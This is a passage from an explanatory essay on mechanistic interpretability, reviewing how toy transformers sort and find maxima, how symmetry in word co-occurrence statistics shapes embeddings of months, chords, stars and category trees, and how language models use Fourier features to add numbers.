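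The method usually still worked when they added random noise to the copies, until the noise was about half as large as the signals. They also proved that the recovery succeeds even if the network is only approximately invariant, within certain bounds. But they had designed the network so that its weights would form irreps, and they knew that every pair of signals was related by a member of some finite group, neither of which is guaranteed for a language model.

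## Sorting and finding the maximum: legible networks without a group

Sorting a list is not a group operation. The lists 8, 3, 5 and 5, 8, 3 both become 3, 5, 8, so no operation can recover the original order from the sorted list. If a network sorts by a legible mechanism, legibility doesn't require a group, although the task's other symmetries might still explain why the mechanism is legible.

### A network that sorts

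In *Mech Interp Challenge*, McDougall (2023) published a small trained transformer and invited readers to work out how it sorts numbers. It has one layer, two attention heads and no MLP neurons. Each input is an unsorted list, a separator and the sorted list, for example 8, 3, 5, SEP, 3, 5, 8. From the separator onwards, the network predicts the next token. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained many versions of this network, usually on lists of ten different whole numbers from 0 to 50.

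In a network without MLP neurons, two tables summarise most of what an attention head does. Each has a row and a column for each of the 52 tokens. The query-key table, or QK circuit, shows how strongly each token attends to each other token. The output-value table, or OV circuit, shows how much attending to a token raises or lowers each logit. A researcher can compute both tables by multiplying weight matrices, without running the network.

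In the QK table, each number has its highest scores for numbers slightly larger than itself. The OV table has large positive entries on its diagonal, which means that attending to a number makes that number the likely output. Together they implement a simple rule: find the smallest number that is larger than the current one, and copy it. The separator attends to the smallest number in the list. For the list 8, 3, 5, the steps are:

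| Current token | Numbers to choose from | Attends most to | Output |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| SEP | 3, 5, 8 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 5, 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The list is then complete, and training ignores anything the network outputs after the final 8.

The real heads follow this rule only roughly. In the published solution, McDougall reports that when three numbers are close together, the smallest often attends more to the largest than to the middle one. The network still usually gets the answer right, because attending to a number also slightly raises the logits of the numbers just below it and lowers those of the numbers just above it. Suppose the current number is 10 and the next two are 12 and 13. Attention to 13 slightly raises the logit for 12, while attention to 12 lowers the logit for 13, so 12 can end up with the higher logit even if 13 gets slightly more attention.

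McDougall also found that the network makes mistakes on lists with large jumps between neighbouring numbers, because such lists are rare in the training data. Urdshals and Urdshals found results consistent with this when they divided the QK tables into regions and calculated the average loss for the sorting steps that rely on each one. The regions for large jumps each account for less than half a percent of the training data and have losses between 0.30 and 0.62, while the regions for smaller jumps have losses between 0.02 and 0.04. In the large-jump regions, the attention scores do not always favour the nearer number, so the tables indicate where the network is likely to fail.

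### How two heads share the work

One attention head is enough for this task. In *Measuring Structure Development in Algorithmic Transformers*, an earlier write-up by Urdshals and Urdshals, a single-head network reached 100 percent accuracy after about 100 training steps. With two heads, training can divide the work between them in several ways.

In vocabulary-splitting, each head handles its own ranges of numbers. One head in McDougall's network deals with numbers from about 28 to 37, and the other with most of the rest. In copy-suppression, both heads attend to the same numbers, but one copies them while the other lowers their logits.

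The state that appears depends on the gaps between neighbouring numbers in the sorted lists. A network trained on lists of ten numbers drawn at random from 0 to 50, where the average gap is about 4.7, split the vocabulary. Urdshals and Urdshals then removed lists with wide gaps until the average fell to 2.2, and a network trained on the remaining lists ended in copy-suppression.

But the average gap does not decide the outcome alone, because removing the wide gaps also makes the gaps less varied. When Urdshals and Urdshals kept the average near 5 and changed the spread, they found both of these states and a third, in which one head does the sorting and the other almost switches off. These are some of their results for lists of ten numbers:

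| Average gap | Variance of the gaps | Usual end state |
|---:|---:|---|
| 2.0 | 1.6 | One head sorts |
| 2.2 | 2.2 | Copy-suppression |
| 4.7 | 14.7 | Vocabulary-splitting |
| 4.8 | 3.9 | One head sorts |
| 5.2 | 8.2 to 10.5 | Copy-suppression |
| 5.2 | 10.8 to 11.0 | Vocabulary-splitting |

The average and the variance together do not fully determine which mechanism the model learns. Lists of 23 numbers with an average gap of 2.2 and a variance of 2.3 led to one-head sorting rather than copy-suppression.

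Urdshals and Urdshals attribute the pattern to weight decay. If the lists vary little, a second head adds little, and weight decay shrinks it. A head with small weights can't dominate any range of numbers, but it can still make a small correction to the other head's output across the whole range. With even less varied lists, the benefit of that correction no longer outweighs the weight-decay penalty. The mechanism also depends on the network's training history. A network that had split the vocabulary moved towards copy-suppression when they continued its training on lists with small gaps, but a copy-suppressing network did not change when they switched it to ordinary lists.

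They can also explain the size of the ranges in networks that split the vocabulary. To separate two close neighbours, a head's attention scores must fall steeply from one number to the next, and they can fall more steeply over a short range. Smaller gaps should therefore lead to steeper slopes and shorter ranges. In the trained networks, the slope multiplied by the average gap stayed close to 0.5 while the average gap varied roughly tenfold. Urdshals and Urdshals did not test this explanation by changing the slopes directly.

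All these networks perform the same task with the same symmetries, so the symmetries can't explain why their heads end up in different states.

### Copy-suppression in GPT-2

Urdshals and Urdshals took the term copy-suppression from work by McDougall and others on GPT-2. In GPT-2, a head attends to a word that an earlier part of the model is already predicting, and lowers that word's logit. The toy network's tables show a similar pattern, which Urdshals and Urdshals count as evidence that networks of very different sizes develop the same structures.

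The match is only partial. In GPT-2, the suppressing head comes after the copying heads and can respond to what they have copied. In the toy network, the two heads run in parallel, so neither receives the other's output. The GPT-2 mechanism also involves an MLP, which the toy network lacks.

The heads also affect confidence differently. The earlier work found evidence that copy-suppression makes GPT-2 less overconfident. When Urdshals and Urdshals replaced the toy network's suppressing head with its average output, accuracy stayed the same, but the loss rose slightly and the probabilities became more spread out, so the head had been making the network a little more confident. They suggest that the head calibrates the copying in both models, because GPT-2 is often wrong and benefits from lower confidence, while the toy network is always right and benefits from higher confidence. This is plausible,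 but almost any small correction that reduces the loss would count as calibration in this sense, so this similarity is weaker than the one in the tables.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

The maximum-finding networks of Gross and colleagues are simpler still, each with one layer, one attention head, no MLP and only 8,320 weights. The attention score rises by about 1.24 for each increase of 1 in the attended number, which ranges from 0 to 63, and hardly depends on the query number.

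An attention head turns scores into weights by exponentiating them, so each number gets about $e^{1.24}\approx3.4$ times as much attention as the next smaller integer. With the list 5, 60, 12, 61, the head gives about 77 percent of its attention to 61 and 23 percent to 60. If 56 replaces 60, the share for 61 rises to 99.8 percent. The head then copies what it attends to. Copying is unreliable only for numbers below about 7, and lists containing only such numbers are roughly 0.01 percent of the inputs.

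The compact proof that guarantees about 95 percent accuracy checks only lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. If the network is right on every such list that can be built from a given list's numbers, it must also be right on the given list, because attention produces a weighted average. This replaces millions of cases with a much smaller set.

Some shorter proofs replace the QK table with its single strongest pattern, which is about 600 times as large as the next one. The best of these proofs still guarantees about 67 percent accuracy. Gross and colleagues also tried keeping only the strongest pattern in each of the several matrices whose product is the QK table. In the worst case, the small errors this left could combine into one orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless.

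The errors don't actually combine that way, but Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation of why they don't. A one-sentence rule can therefore describe a network well and still leave part of its behavior without a short explanation. This limits how legible the maximum-finding networks are, but it isn't caused by the absence of a group.

### The symmetries that sorting has

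Sorting and finding the maximum have one obvious exact symmetry, since shuffling the input doesn't change the answer. The networks have this symmetry too. When Gross and colleagues deleted the part of the attention scores that depends on position, average accuracy went from 99.92 to 99.93 percent.

This symmetry shortens the description, which doesn't have to mention positions. But the symmetry can't explain why a short description exists. Suppose someone assigned a random answer to every possible set of four numbers and trained a network to reproduce the answers. The order of the input still wouldn't matter, but no description could be much shorter than the full list of answers.

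A second symmetry holds only approximately. Adding 1 to every number in a list adds 1 to every number in the sorted list, unless the list contains 50, the largest number allowed, as about a fifth of the ten-number lists do. Adding 10 to every number works for only about 9 percent of lists. On a clock, by contrast, one can shift any input by any amount.

*Measuring Structure Development in Algorithmic Transformers* tracked how closely the QK and OV tables follow this approximate symmetry, using a measure that is high when the entries depend mainly on the difference between two numbers. The standard two-head network reached about 1.75, while a network trained without weight decay or layer normalisation (a step that rescales the residual stream) reached only about 0.35. The second network still sorted perfectly, but its tables were noisier and harder to read. This comparison can't establish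 whether the symmetry makes the tables legible, because the clean diagonal stripes that raise the measure also make a table easy to read.

The maximum-finding networks give the symmetry argument somewhat better support. Their attention weights grow roughly like $e^{1.24n}$, so adding 1 to every number multiplies all the weights by the same factor. This factor cancels when the head normalizes the weights, so the attention pattern stays the same. Shifting a complex wave likewise only multiplies it by a constant. An approximate shift symmetry might therefore help explain why the scores rise in roughly equal steps.

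If the scores rose unevenly, by 1 at some steps and by 3 at others, the head would still attend most to the largest number and would be just as easy to describe. Both tasks depend on the order of the numbers. Replacing 3, 5, 8 with 10, 11, 40 isn't a shift, but it preserves the order, and the sorted list changes to match. A program that only compares numbers would handle both lists equally well, but the sorting network does worse on lists with large jumps.

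These networks are therefore evidence against the claim that legibility requires an exact symmetry like the clock's. Legibility might still require an approximate symmetry or some other regularity. That weaker claim gives much less support to the argument about language, because the lack of an exact symmetry in text would not be enough to rule out legible mechanisms.

### Small networks and small vocabularies

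Perhaps the toy networks are legible simply because they are small. A vocabulary of 52 tokens gives tables with 2,704 entries, few enough for a person to view as an image. With 50,000 tokens, each table would have 2.5 billion entries. Having only one layer also helps, because the heads' contributions add together and no later layer transforms them.

A network with few weights can still be hard to understand. *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), presents a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, trained on algorithmic tasks. The largest one that ARC's researchers believe they more or less understand has 32 weights. They put substantial effort into another with 432 weights but failed to understand it fully. This network finds the position of the second-largest number in a list, a task close to that of Gross and colleagues, whose networks have about 20 times as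 many weights.

The 432-weight network is recurrent, so each step depends on the result of the one before, and it has no attention tables to read. That may explain why it is harder to understand than a larger one-layer transformer. ARC also sets a high standard. *AlgZoo* says it would be a major breakthrough to derive an estimate from the mechanism of one of these larger networks that is as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation. The sorting network might not meet that standard either, since Urdshals and Urdshals describe their interpretation as approximate.

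### Irregular operations as a control

Power and colleagues' experiments are a useful control because they kept the network the same and changed the operation. Their transformers had two layers and about 400,000 weights, excluding embeddings. For the operations modulo 97, the vocabulary was tiny and a correct program takes one line.

The task $x^3+xy^2+y$ has a small vocabulary and a known formula, but the networks trained on it only memorised their examples. A table of memorised examples has no description much shorter than the table itself, so a network is legible only if training also finds a regular solution.

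The finding that less symmetrical operations needed more data only weakly supports premise 2. One symmetry that helped was giving the same result when $x$ and $y$ are swapped. For instance, $x^2+xy+y^2$ has this symmetry and needed less data than $x^2+xy+y^2+x$, which lacks it. Power and colleagues suspect that this effect comes partly from the architecture, because a transformer can easily learn to ignore the order of its inputs. Subtraction also needed more data than addition, although its shift symmetry is just as exact.

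A network that generalises is not necessarily legible. Power and colleagues did not work out, for example, how the networks that learned the hybrid of division and subtraction compute it. The failures to generalise are also specific to their training set-up and limit of 100,000 steps.

### Analysts who already know a program

Some critics of mechanistic interpretability explain its success with toy tasks differently. To explain a network, a researcher has to guess what program it might be running and then test the guess. The critics argue that guessing is the hard part, and that toy tasks make it easy because any programmer can write a program that sorts a list. People use deep learning for tasks where nobody knows how to write the program. On this view, the toy results are weak evidence about large models, whether or not the tasks are symmetric. The critics add that researchers seldom explain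 why they chose a particular task, so they may have picked the ones that happened to work. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues more mildly that researchers should analyse problems that matter rather than choosing only toy problems.

The usual defense of toy tasks is that simple systems let researchers isolate causes. Urdshals and Urdshals compare their network to the simple organisms that biologists study to understand more complex ones. For example, they could change the spread of the gaps while keeping the average almost the same, and see the heads settle into a different state. Doing the same for a language model would mean retraining it many times on text that differed in only one known respect.

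This reply justifies studying toy networks, but it doesn't answer the point about guessing. A better answer is that researchers often knew a program for the task without knowing which program the network used. Nanda and colleagues' network, for example, does not use the obvious method for modular addition. A textbook sorting program contains nothing like a head that specialises in the numbers from 28 to 37. A program that finds the second-largest number in a list is easy to write, but knowing how to write one has not been enough to explain ARC's 432-weight network.

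Knowing the task still helped a lot. For example, researchers knew to arrange the rows of the sorting tables in numerical order, which makes the diagonal pattern visible. The critics' explanation is hard to rule out with toy networks alone, because in every case so far the analyst could have written a correct program for the task.

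## Symmetry in the statistics of natural language

A language model learns from a vast number of sentences, and the frequencies of words across them can have a symmetry that individual sentences lack. This challenges premise 3 of the symmetry argument, that natural language has no symmetries like those of the toy tasks. For example, if January and February appear together about as often as June and July, and the same is true of every other pair of neighbouring months, then replacing each month with the next leaves a table of these counts nearly unchanged.

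### From word counts to vectors

Such symmetries are easiest to study in word embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every sentence. The best-known method, word2vec, pulls together the vectors of words that often occur near each other and pushes apart the vectors of unrelated words. Everything it learns therefore comes from how often pairs of words co-occur.

Let $P_i$ be the frequency of word $i$, and let $P_{ij}$ be the frequency with which words $i$ and $j$ occur within a few words of each other. If text were a random scatter of words, $P_{ij}$ would equal $P_iP_j$. The normalised co-occurrence matrix measures the departure from chance:

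$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\left(P_{ij}+P_iP_j\right)}.$$

$M_{ij}$ is 0 for a pair that co-occurs as often as chance predicts, 0.67 for a pair that co-occurs twice as often, 1 for three times as often, and −2 for a pair that never co-occurs. Near chance level, $M_{ij}$ is almost the same as the logarithm of $P_{ij}/(P_iP_j)$, which linguists call pointwise mutual information.

Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that word2vec would make the dot products of its vectors equal to this logarithm (up to a constant) if the vectors had enough dimensions. In practice they have far fewer dimensions than there are words, so the fit can only be approximate, and the 2014 result did not establish which approximation training reaches. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, answered this for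 a close relative of word2vec. They kept only the first terms of a series expansion of the loss, used one vector per word instead of two, and weighted the word pairs so that errors on all pairs count equally. Apart from constants, the loss is then the squared difference between $M$ and the table of dot products.

The best vectors with $d$ dimensions come from the $d$ eigenvectors of $M$ with the largest eigenvalues. If $\phi_\mu(i)$ is the entry for word $i$ in the eigenvector numbered $\mu$, and $\lambda_\mu$ is its eigenvalue, then the word's coordinate in that direction is

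$$\sqrt{\lambda_\mu}\,\phi_\mu(i).$$

Eigenvectors with large eigenvalues spread the words widely, and the embedding has too few dimensions to include the weakest ones. The model also learns the directions one at a time, starting with the largest eigenvalue. On two billion tokens of Wikipedia, the simplified method produced embeddings very similar to word2vec's in their main directions and benchmark scores. So one can predict the arrangement of the words from the eigenvectors of $M$, without any training.

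### Four seasons on a circle

A symmetry of $M$ can determine its eigenvectors. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) assume that within a family of words such as the months, $M_{ij}$ depends only on the distance between $i$ and $j$, which they call translation symmetry. If the family is cyclic, the part of $M$ for that family is shift-invariant, so its eigenvectors are waves, as in modular addition.

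Four seasons are enough to show how this works. Suppose that the co-occurrence value is 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons, and 0.2 for opposite ones:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5&0.2&0.5\\0.5&1&0.5&0.2\\0.2&0.5&1&0.5\\0.5&0.2&0.5&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvectors and eigenvalues are:

| Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter | Eigenvalue |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 2.2 |
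| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 − 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.2 |

Researchers usually subtract a family's average vector before plotting the family. This centring removes the first eigenvector, which has the same entry for every season. The next two eigenvectors have equal eigenvalues. When each is scaled to length 1 and multiplied by $\sqrt{0.8}$, they put spring at (0.63, 0), summer at (0, 0.63), autumn at (−0.63, 0) and winter at (0, −0.63), which are evenly spaced points on a circle. The last eigenvector raises spring and autumn by 0.22 and lowers summer and winter by the same amount, which bends the circle into a saddle.

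Real counts are never exactly symmetric. Suppose the value for spring and autumn is 0.3 instead of 0.2, while the value for summer and winter stays at 0.2. One eigenvalue of the pair falls to 0.7 and the other stays at 0.8, so the circle becomes an ellipse about 6 percent narrower in one direction, with the seasons still in the right order. Language can therefore produce the same kind of feature as arithmetic without exact symmetry, provided that the departures from symmetry are small compared with the gaps between the eigenvalues.

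### Months, years and states

Karkada and colleagues measured co-occurrence in 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of the 25,000 most frequent words. For the months, $M_{ij}$ fell off roughly exponentially with the interval and varied fairly little with the position in the calendar. If $\sigma$ is the range of this decay, the theory gives a wave with wavenumber $k$ (proportional to its frequency) an amplitude of about

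$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2k^2}}$$

before a scaling that is the same for every wave. The slowest waves are the strongest, which explains why the two main directions show a circle and the next ones only add ripples to it.

Years do not wrap around, so no shift maps the whole family onto itself. Karkada and colleagues still solved this case for exponential decay. The eigenvectors are again waves, but they no longer fit a whole number of cycles. The slowest completes between half a cycle and a full cycle from the first year to the last, so it mostly separates early years from late ones. The second separates the middle years from those at both ends, and together the two trace an open curve. The theory also explains the earlier observation that a weighted sum of a language model's activations can recover a date. A sum of waves can approximate a straight line, and each extra wave improves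 the approximation.

US states are spread unevenly over two dimensions, so there is no exact formula for the eigenvectors. For the 48 contiguous states, the researchers assumed that co-occurrence depends only on distance and computed the eigenvectors numerically. The strongest ones vary slowly across the map, for instance from one coast to the other.

The Wikipedia embeddings had the predicted shapes for months, years and states. So did the internal activations of Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with about two billion parameters, on prompts such as "In the year 1776". The comparison with Gemma is mainly visual, and the proofs cover only word embeddings. Some of Gemma's structure is unrelated to time or place. The model processes years digit by digit, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar activations, and its strongest pattern for the states mainly distinguishes two-token names, such as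 New York.

The word embeddings depart from symmetry for easily traced reasons. "May" is also a verb, which pulls it off the circle, so the researchers left it out when they calculated the main directions. Wikipedia has so many articles about the two world wars that the curve of years has kinks at those dates. The simplest version of the theory assumes that $M$ has no negative eigenvalues, but about half are negative in the Wikipedia data. As a result, the theory predicts the relative sizes of the waves better than their absolute sizes.

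### A circle without the month pairs

To test whether the circle depends on how often the months occur with each other, Karkada and colleagues set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to chance level, as if they had removed the sentences that mention two months. They then recomputed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for the whole vocabulary. The months (again without May) still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products closely matched the erased co-occurrence values.

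The order must have come from other words. "Ski" appears near "December" more often than near "August", and for "beach" it is the other way round. The proposed explanation is a latent variable, here the time of year $t$, which affects the frequency of many words without appearing in the text as such. Each seasonal word $i$ has a favourite time $t_i$, and its frequency at time $t$ is

$$P(i\mid t)=P_i\,[1+g(t-t_i)],$$

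where $g$ is largest at zero and averages zero over the year. If words occur independently of each other once the time of year is fixed, averaging over the year gives

$$P_{ij}=P_iP_j\,[1+K(t_i-t_j)],$$

where $K(\Delta)$ is the average of $g(u)\,g(u+\Delta)$ over the year. The co-occurrence of two seasonal words then depends only on the interval between their favourite times. Translation symmetry no longer has to be an assumption, because it follows from the fact that the year has no special starting point.

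The same model explains why the circle survives when the month pairs are erased. With $N$ seasonal words, the eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to $N$. The erasure affects only 144 entries, however large $N$ is, so in a large vocabulary the leading eigenvectors barely change. This depends on compressing the embedding, because in the idealised theory an embedding with as many dimensions as words would reproduce the erased entries too, and the circle would disappear.

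To check the explanation, the researchers built embeddings from only the 12 months and ten seasonal words, with the month pairs still erased. The months came out in the right order, but not when the number words "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words. The researchers had picked the seasonal words for their strong association with the months, so those words had to carry some information about them. But the failure with number words suggests that the method doesn't produce the order by itself. Randomly chosen words also helped, though it took many more of them.

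The experiment removes the information in the month pairs but keeps their symmetry, because a block of zeros looks the same under any reordering of the months. It shows that a feature can come from outside the words that display it. Someone who examined only the month pairs in the altered data would find no pattern and might wrongly conclude that an embedding could not contain a circle.

### Chords and stars

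Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend the theory from shifts around a circle to families of words on which any finite group acts, and to some continuous groups such as the rotations of a sphere. They assume that $M_{ij}$ stays the same when a member of the group moves both words, and prove that the words' coordinates are then entries of the group's irreps, which toy networks also use to combine permutations. But a toy network learns to carry out the group operation, whereas here the group only describes a regularity in the data. The counts determine the eigenvalues, and so which irreps are prominent.

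They tested the theory on months, musical chords, and stars and constellations. In the table, the third column is the share of the variation that remains after averaging entries that the symmetry treats as equal. For stars and constellations, this is the variation in similarities between activations in the language model Mistral Large 2. The last two columns compare the predicted positions with the actual ones, where a cosine of 1 means they point in the same direction.

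| Family | Data | Share explained | Cosine with prediction | Cosine with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 12 months | 17 million words of Wikipedia | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.35 |
| 24 chords | 371 Bach chorales | 0.822 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| 188 sky objects | Mistral Large 2 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| 39 sky objects | Four astronomy books | not given | 0.55 | 0.22 |

The cosines somewhat overstate how well the predictions match the data, because the researchers rotated each prediction to fit the data as closely as possible. For the months and chords, they also estimated the prediction from the data. They fitted the shuffled labels in the same way, so the gap between the last two columns is more informative than the cosine alone.

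Measurements for the months confirm the earlier result. Storan and colleagues got a cosine of 0.96, but only by counting just the occurrences of "may" that looked like dates, about 16 percent of the total. With all occurrences included, the cosine was 0.90. An exact symmetry would also give the two main directions equal eigenvalues, but the eigenvalues were 2.17 and 1.59. The months therefore lie on an ellipse about 17 percent longer in one direction than in the other, much like the uneven seasons.

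The 24 chords are the major and minor triads. Transposition raises every note of a chord by the same interval, and inversion turns the pattern of notes upside down, which swaps major and minor. Together they form a group of 24 moves with the same structure as the rotations and reflections of a regular 12-sided polygon, and the order of the moves matters. Requiring symmetry under inversion as well as transposition lowers the share explained only from 0.830 to 0.822, while reducing the number of independent values allowed in the table of counts from 26 to 19. In the strongest direction pair, the chords form the circle of fifths, a standard arrangement in music theory in which neighbouring chords are a fifth apart.

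Storan and colleagues also tested the chord experiment on new data. A symmetric table fitted to only 12 chorales predicted the embeddings from a separate set of chorales with a cosine of 0.89, while the raw counts needed about 50 chorales to do as well. This is good evidence that the symmetry captures something real about Bach's harmony. It is less relevant to language, because the twelve-note scale is built from equal steps and words have no such scale.

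In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) gave seven open models prompts such as "on star maps X lies beside", replacing X with each of 188 stars, constellations and other objects. They predicted each object's position in the sky from the model's activations, using a linear formula fitted to all the other objects. In six of the models, the best predictions explained 65–85 percent of the variation in position, and typical errors were as low as 12 to 21 degrees.

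If the co-occurrence of two objects depends only on the angle between them, the theory predicts that the coordinates should be spherical harmonics, the equivalent on a sphere of waves on a circle. The three harmonics of the first degree are the coordinates of a point on the sphere. There are five of the second degree, seven of the third, and so on. Storan and colleagues re-examined the activations and found this sequence in five of the seven models, along with some extra directions, such as one that separates stars from constellations. Mixtral-8x22B was a borderline case, and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, showed little of the structure.

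The connection to text is weaker. The analysis of the models uses similarities between activations in place of word counts, so it shows that the activations are symmetric but not that the training text is. For text, the researchers searched 24 old astronomy books and kept the four in which objects that are close in the sky tend to appear together. Choosing books this way makes a match more likely, but the cosine was still only 0.55. In simulations, reaching the match seen in Mistral Large 2 took 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind.

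The tendency was absent in the 17 million words of Wikipedia, where the correlation between co-occurrence and closeness in the sky was 0.01. One reason is that names such as Peacock and Mimosa usually refer to something other than a star. If this symmetry did shape the language models, it probably came from a small, specialised part of their training data. Storan and colleagues think it plausible that the models were trained on enough stargazing material, but couldn't check without the training data.

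### Trees and paired attributes

Many words belong to hierarchies instead of circles or maps: an owl is a bird, and a bird is an animal. Nava and Wyart (2026) found in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* that these hierarchies can have a symmetry too. They measured the distance between two words as the number of steps between them in WordNet, a database of such relations, and found that average co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with distance. In an idealised tree where co-occurrence depends only on distance, swapping two sibling branches leaves the co-occurrence table unchanged.

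The numbers from the season example can illustrate the difference this makes. A hypothetical tree has four words at its ends, with "bird" and "fish" on the animal branch and "flower" and "tree" on the plant branch. Siblings have a co-occurrence value of 0.5, and all other pairs have a value of 0.2.

| Bird | Fish | Flower | Tree | Eigenvalue |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1.1 |
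| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |

After centring, the strongest direction separates animals from plants, and the weaker ones separate bird from fish and flower from tree. These contrasts are at least as easy for a person to interpret as waves. Nava and Wyart prove that broad divisions also come before fine ones in larger category trees, as long as co-occurrence is positive and falls with distance.

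They then sampled many small trees from WordNet, each with three levels of branching. The main directions in word2vec-style embeddings, and in the unembedding vectors of the language model Gemma 2B, matched the predictions much better than they did when the words were shuffled. The sample was favourable, though, because the researchers chose regular trees in which every branch divides in two and left out words whose meaning was ambiguous within the set.

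Karkada and colleagues also analyse a model in which each word has a favourite season and several two-valued attributes, such as male or female and singular or plural. The symmetry consists of shifting the season of both words in a pair or flipping the same attribute in both. The circle and the attributes then occupy directions at right angles to each other, so they do not interfere. This builds on earlier work that used such attributes to explain why the vector for "king", minus "man" plus "woman", lands near "queen". The calculation assumes an idealised vocabulary, however, and real attributes are rarely independent.

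### What word pairs leave out

Premise 3 is therefore true of exact symmetries but too strong for statistical ones. How much this matters for language models depends on how much of language the statistical symmetries cover. The cases above are favourable, because Storan and colleagues acknowledge that they chose families of words that have a symmetry and that many other families will not. The twelve months are also a tiny part of a 25,000-word vocabulary, even if the seasons slightly affect the statistics of many other words.

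The theory is also limited to pairs of words and ignores their order. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same pairs. A word embedding also gives each word a single vector, while a language model adjusts the vector to the context. Given only the word "May", Gemma 2 2B places it off the circle at every layer. When "May" follows "The month of the year is", the distortion fades through the layers. The theory doesn't explain this correction.

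Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, tested how well averages of this kind work in real models. They tried to predict the average vector of each of the thousand most common tokens at every layer of GPT-2. When they replaced the model's attention with its average over a large body of text, the predictions had a mean cosine of 0.91 with the true averages. Using co-occurrence counts in place of attention gave 0.83, only slightly better than the 0.80 from processing each token without context. The pattern was similar in Gemma 2, where the corresponding cosines were 0.83, 0.72 and 0.69.

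Adler and colleagues tested when the averages stop being enough, using published copies of the Pythia models saved throughout training. For common tokens, they replaced the output of every attention head with an estimate that depends on which tokens are present but not on their order. For roughly the first hundred training steps, this had almost no effect on the models' predictions. After that, the loss with the replacement began to rise above normal, and it climbed sharply around steps 1,000 to 2,000, when attention heads that continue repeated sequences are known to form.

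By the end of training, the 12-billion-parameter model predicted text much better than the 160-million-parameter one, but with the replacement in place the models performed about equally well. Most of the larger models' advantage must therefore come from handling context. This seriously limits what we can infer about frontier models from word-pair symmetries, because the symmetries describe the part of the computation that differs least between large and small models.

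A symmetry in the counts also doesn't establish what a model does with the resulting shape. Asked directly for coordinates, gpt-oss-120b placed more than 70 percent of the sky objects within one degree, even though it had the weakest sphere of the seven models. The other models also gave coordinates far more accurate than any that could be read from their spheres, so the sphere is unlikely to be the source of those answers. It also weakened when Berdnikov and Liokumovich used prompts about other things, such as a star's age or temperature. They leave its purpose open. Other researchers have used interventions to test whether models use the circle of weekdays.

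Nobody has described a symmetry of this kind for many parts of language, such as the rules of grammar, the effect of "not" on the rest of a sentence, and the way a conclusion depends on an argument made several paragraphs earlier. Adler and colleagues likewise find that their averages poorly capture syntax, the use of position, and learning from examples in the prompt. Some of these may have regularities that no one has recognised yet, as the multiplication networks once did. So far, the statistical symmetries explain where a model places certain words, but do little to explain how it combines those words into the meaning of a sentence.

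## How language models add numbers

Researchers have studied addition closely in both toy networks and language models. Addition has the same exact symmetry in text as in a toy task. If exact symmetry were enough to make a mechanism legible, the way language models add should be one of their easiest mechanisms to explain.

The toy networks added numbers modulo 113 and received each number as an arbitrary symbol. Language models instead add whole numbers without wrapping around, and they learn about numbers from text in which they appear as decimal digits. Some models have a single token for every number up to several hundred, while others split each number into its digits.

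### Approximate size and last digit

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of addition in a pretrained model. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260. The fine-tuned model answered 99.74 percent of the test questions correctly. To see what each layer contributed, they converted its output into logits for the possible answers. For 15 and 93, one MLP layer gave higher logits to all even numbers, and another to numbers with the same last digit as the correct answer, 108. Most MLP layers also gave higher logits to numbers close to 108.

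A Fourier transform over the possible answers separated these effects. Slow waves, which take many numbers to complete a cycle, carried the approximate size of the answer. Fast waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 carried its last digit. Zhou and colleagues then removed one kind of wave at a time from the outputs of the attention layers, the MLP layers or both. The table gives the model's accuracy after each removal.

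| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The model's mistakes also fit this division of labour. Without slow waves in the MLPs, it tended to miss by 10, 50 or 100, so it still got the last digit right. It missed by less than 6 when the attention layers had no fast waves.

In these networks, the high-frequency Fourier features came from pretraining on ordinary text, not from training on addition, even though addition has an exact symmetry. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same architecture on addition alone, starting from random weights, it reached 94.4 percent accuracy, showed no Fourier features and was often off by one. A smaller GPT-2 trained this way reached only 54 percent. When they gave the smaller model a pretrained model's number embeddings, froze them and trained everything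 else from scratch, it reached 100 percent in all five runs.

### A helix for each number

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models without fine-tuning them: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have between six and eight billion parameters. On sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, their accuracies were 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 percent. The researchers proposed that each model represents a number $a$ as a fixed matrix $C$ multiplied by nine quantities:

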